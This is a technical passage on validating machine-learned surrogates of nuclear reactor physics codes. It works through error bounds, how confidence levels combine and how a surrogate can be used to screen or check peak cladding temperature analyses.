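Suppose a physics code gives an upper bound of 1150 °C for the peak cladding temperature, including the code's own uncertainty. The limit is 1204 °C, so the margin is 54 °C. The plant's owner wants to use a surrogate of that code for later versions of the analysis. The surrogate also gives 1150 °C for this accident, but in other versions it might give a lower temperature than the code would, so the developer has to bound that error.

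If the code's upper bound is 1150 °C, a surrogate with an error bound of 30 °C gives 1180 °C, which passes, while one with an error bound of 70 °C gives 1220 °C, which fails. The second surrogate could still be good enough for a plant where the code's upper bound is 1100 °C, because the total would be 1170 °C. A single pass mark for all surrogates, such as an R² of 0.99, therefore makes little sense.

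Running the surrogate more often doesn't reduce the 30 °C. If its predictions were 25 °C too low in severe accidents, a million runs would precisely locate their 95th percentile, but that value would still be 25 °C too low. Reducing the 30 °C takes more runs of the physics code, either to train a better surrogate or to measure its error more precisely. With the 99 test runs in the earlier example, the 98th smallest error gave the 95/95 bound. With 1,000 test runs, the 962nd smallest error is enough, and this bound is usually lower because it is closer to the true 95th percentile of the error.

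#### Adding two 95 percent bounds

The sum of 1180 °C may cover only 90 percent of cases, although each of the two bounds behind it covers 95 percent. Suppose the accident has 1,000 equally likely versions and the owner runs the surrogate on all of them. The predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 1050 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C, so about 950 are below 1150 °C. The error bound of 30 °C also holds for 950 versions, but not necessarily the same ones. In the worst case, 50 predictions are above 1150 °C and 50 others are more than 30 °C too low, so the sum covers only 900 versions. Confidence levels combine in the same way, so if each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 percent.

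The 24 °C margin below the limit helps, but it is not quite enough to meet the target of 950. About 981 predictions are below 1174 °C, so an error of up to 30 °C can't take them over the limit. If 50 of those have larger errors, the owner can guarantee only 931.

One remedy is a 30 °C error bound that holds for 97.5 percent of versions. At most 25 versions could then have larger errors, which leaves at least 956. The developer can establish such a bound with 95 percent confidence by taking the largest underprediction in 119 random test runs of the code, because 0.975¹¹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the owner had run the surrogate only on a random sample of versions, both bounds would need 97.5 percent confidence, and the developer would need 146 test runs.

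#### When errors partly cancel

Analysts often combine independent errors with a square root instead of adding them, which can reverse the verdict on the less accurate surrogate. The upper bound of 1150 °C is 100 °C above the average prediction, so the combined allowance is

√(100² + 70²) ≈ 122 °C

and the result is 1172 °C. The surrogate that failed by 16 °C now passes by 32 °C, although nobody has improved it.

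Combining the uncertainties as the square root of the sum of their squares is legitimate if the surrogate's errors average zero and don't depend on the accident's severity. There is good reason to doubt both conditions, because the early version of the Korean network mostly underpredicted rising temperatures and surrogates tend to smooth out sudden changes. A reviewer should therefore insist on adding the uncertainties directly unless the developer has compared the surrogate with the code in many of the hottest cases and found no such pattern.

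Developers can also train a surrogate to underpredict less often. Jakeman and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats errors in both directions equally, and suggest an asymmetric penalty for models that have to capture large events. A surrogate trained with a heavier penalty on underprediction would tend to predict temperatures that are slightly too high, which uses up some of the margin but is safer than predicting them too low.

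### Three arrangements

If the surrogate works alone, whether the plant passes depends on its prediction and error bound, and no later calculation can reveal a mistake. The developer would have to meet every demand in the table above and show that the error bound holds for severe accidents in particular. In the example, a surrogate with a bound of 30 °C that holds for 97.5 percent of versions passes. One with a bound of 70 °C can clear only the 919 versions with predictions below 1134 °C, so it fails even if the bound holds for every version.

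The owner could instead run the physics code on every version that the surrogate can't clear. The less accurate surrogate would require 81 code runs. If its predictions are roughly right, only about five of those versions will exceed the limit, and the plant passes comfortably. But 59 random runs of the code would have given a 95/95 bound without a surrogate, so this approach is worthwhile only if the owner also needs to know which versions come closest to the limit. The more accurate surrogate would require about 19 code runs.

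This arrangement resembles what the NRC accepted for sensors, where a low-effort method monitors everything and a trusted method checks part of it. As in the earlier screening example, the trusted method would miss any version that the surrogate wrongly cleared, so the owner also needs to audit a random sample of the cleared versions.

In the last arrangement, the physics code does the whole analysis and the surrogate is used only to check the result. Suppose the code gives 1150 °C for one version and the surrogate gives 1190 °C. If the surrogate's error is almost always below 30 °C, the 40 °C gap suggests a mistake, perhaps in the code's input file. If its error can reach 70 °C, that error alone could explain the gap. Even a surrogate that only checks the code needs a tested error bound, because it can't reveal mistakes smaller than its error.

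The value of the check depends on how the surrogate was trained. A surrogate trained on the same code can expose a wrong input or a badly chosen option, but it would have repeated the old fuel codes' error in conductivity. One trained on experiments or on a different code might also expose faulty physics. The engineers should decide beforehand how large a difference between the two results they will investigate. Otherwise, they could easily cite the surrogate only when it agrees with the code.

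A bad surrogate does the least harm in this role, because it can at worst raise a false alarm or give false reassurance about a number the code produced. This use also generally needs no license amendment. But the owner still has to run the code for the whole analysis, so the surrogate saves no computing time.
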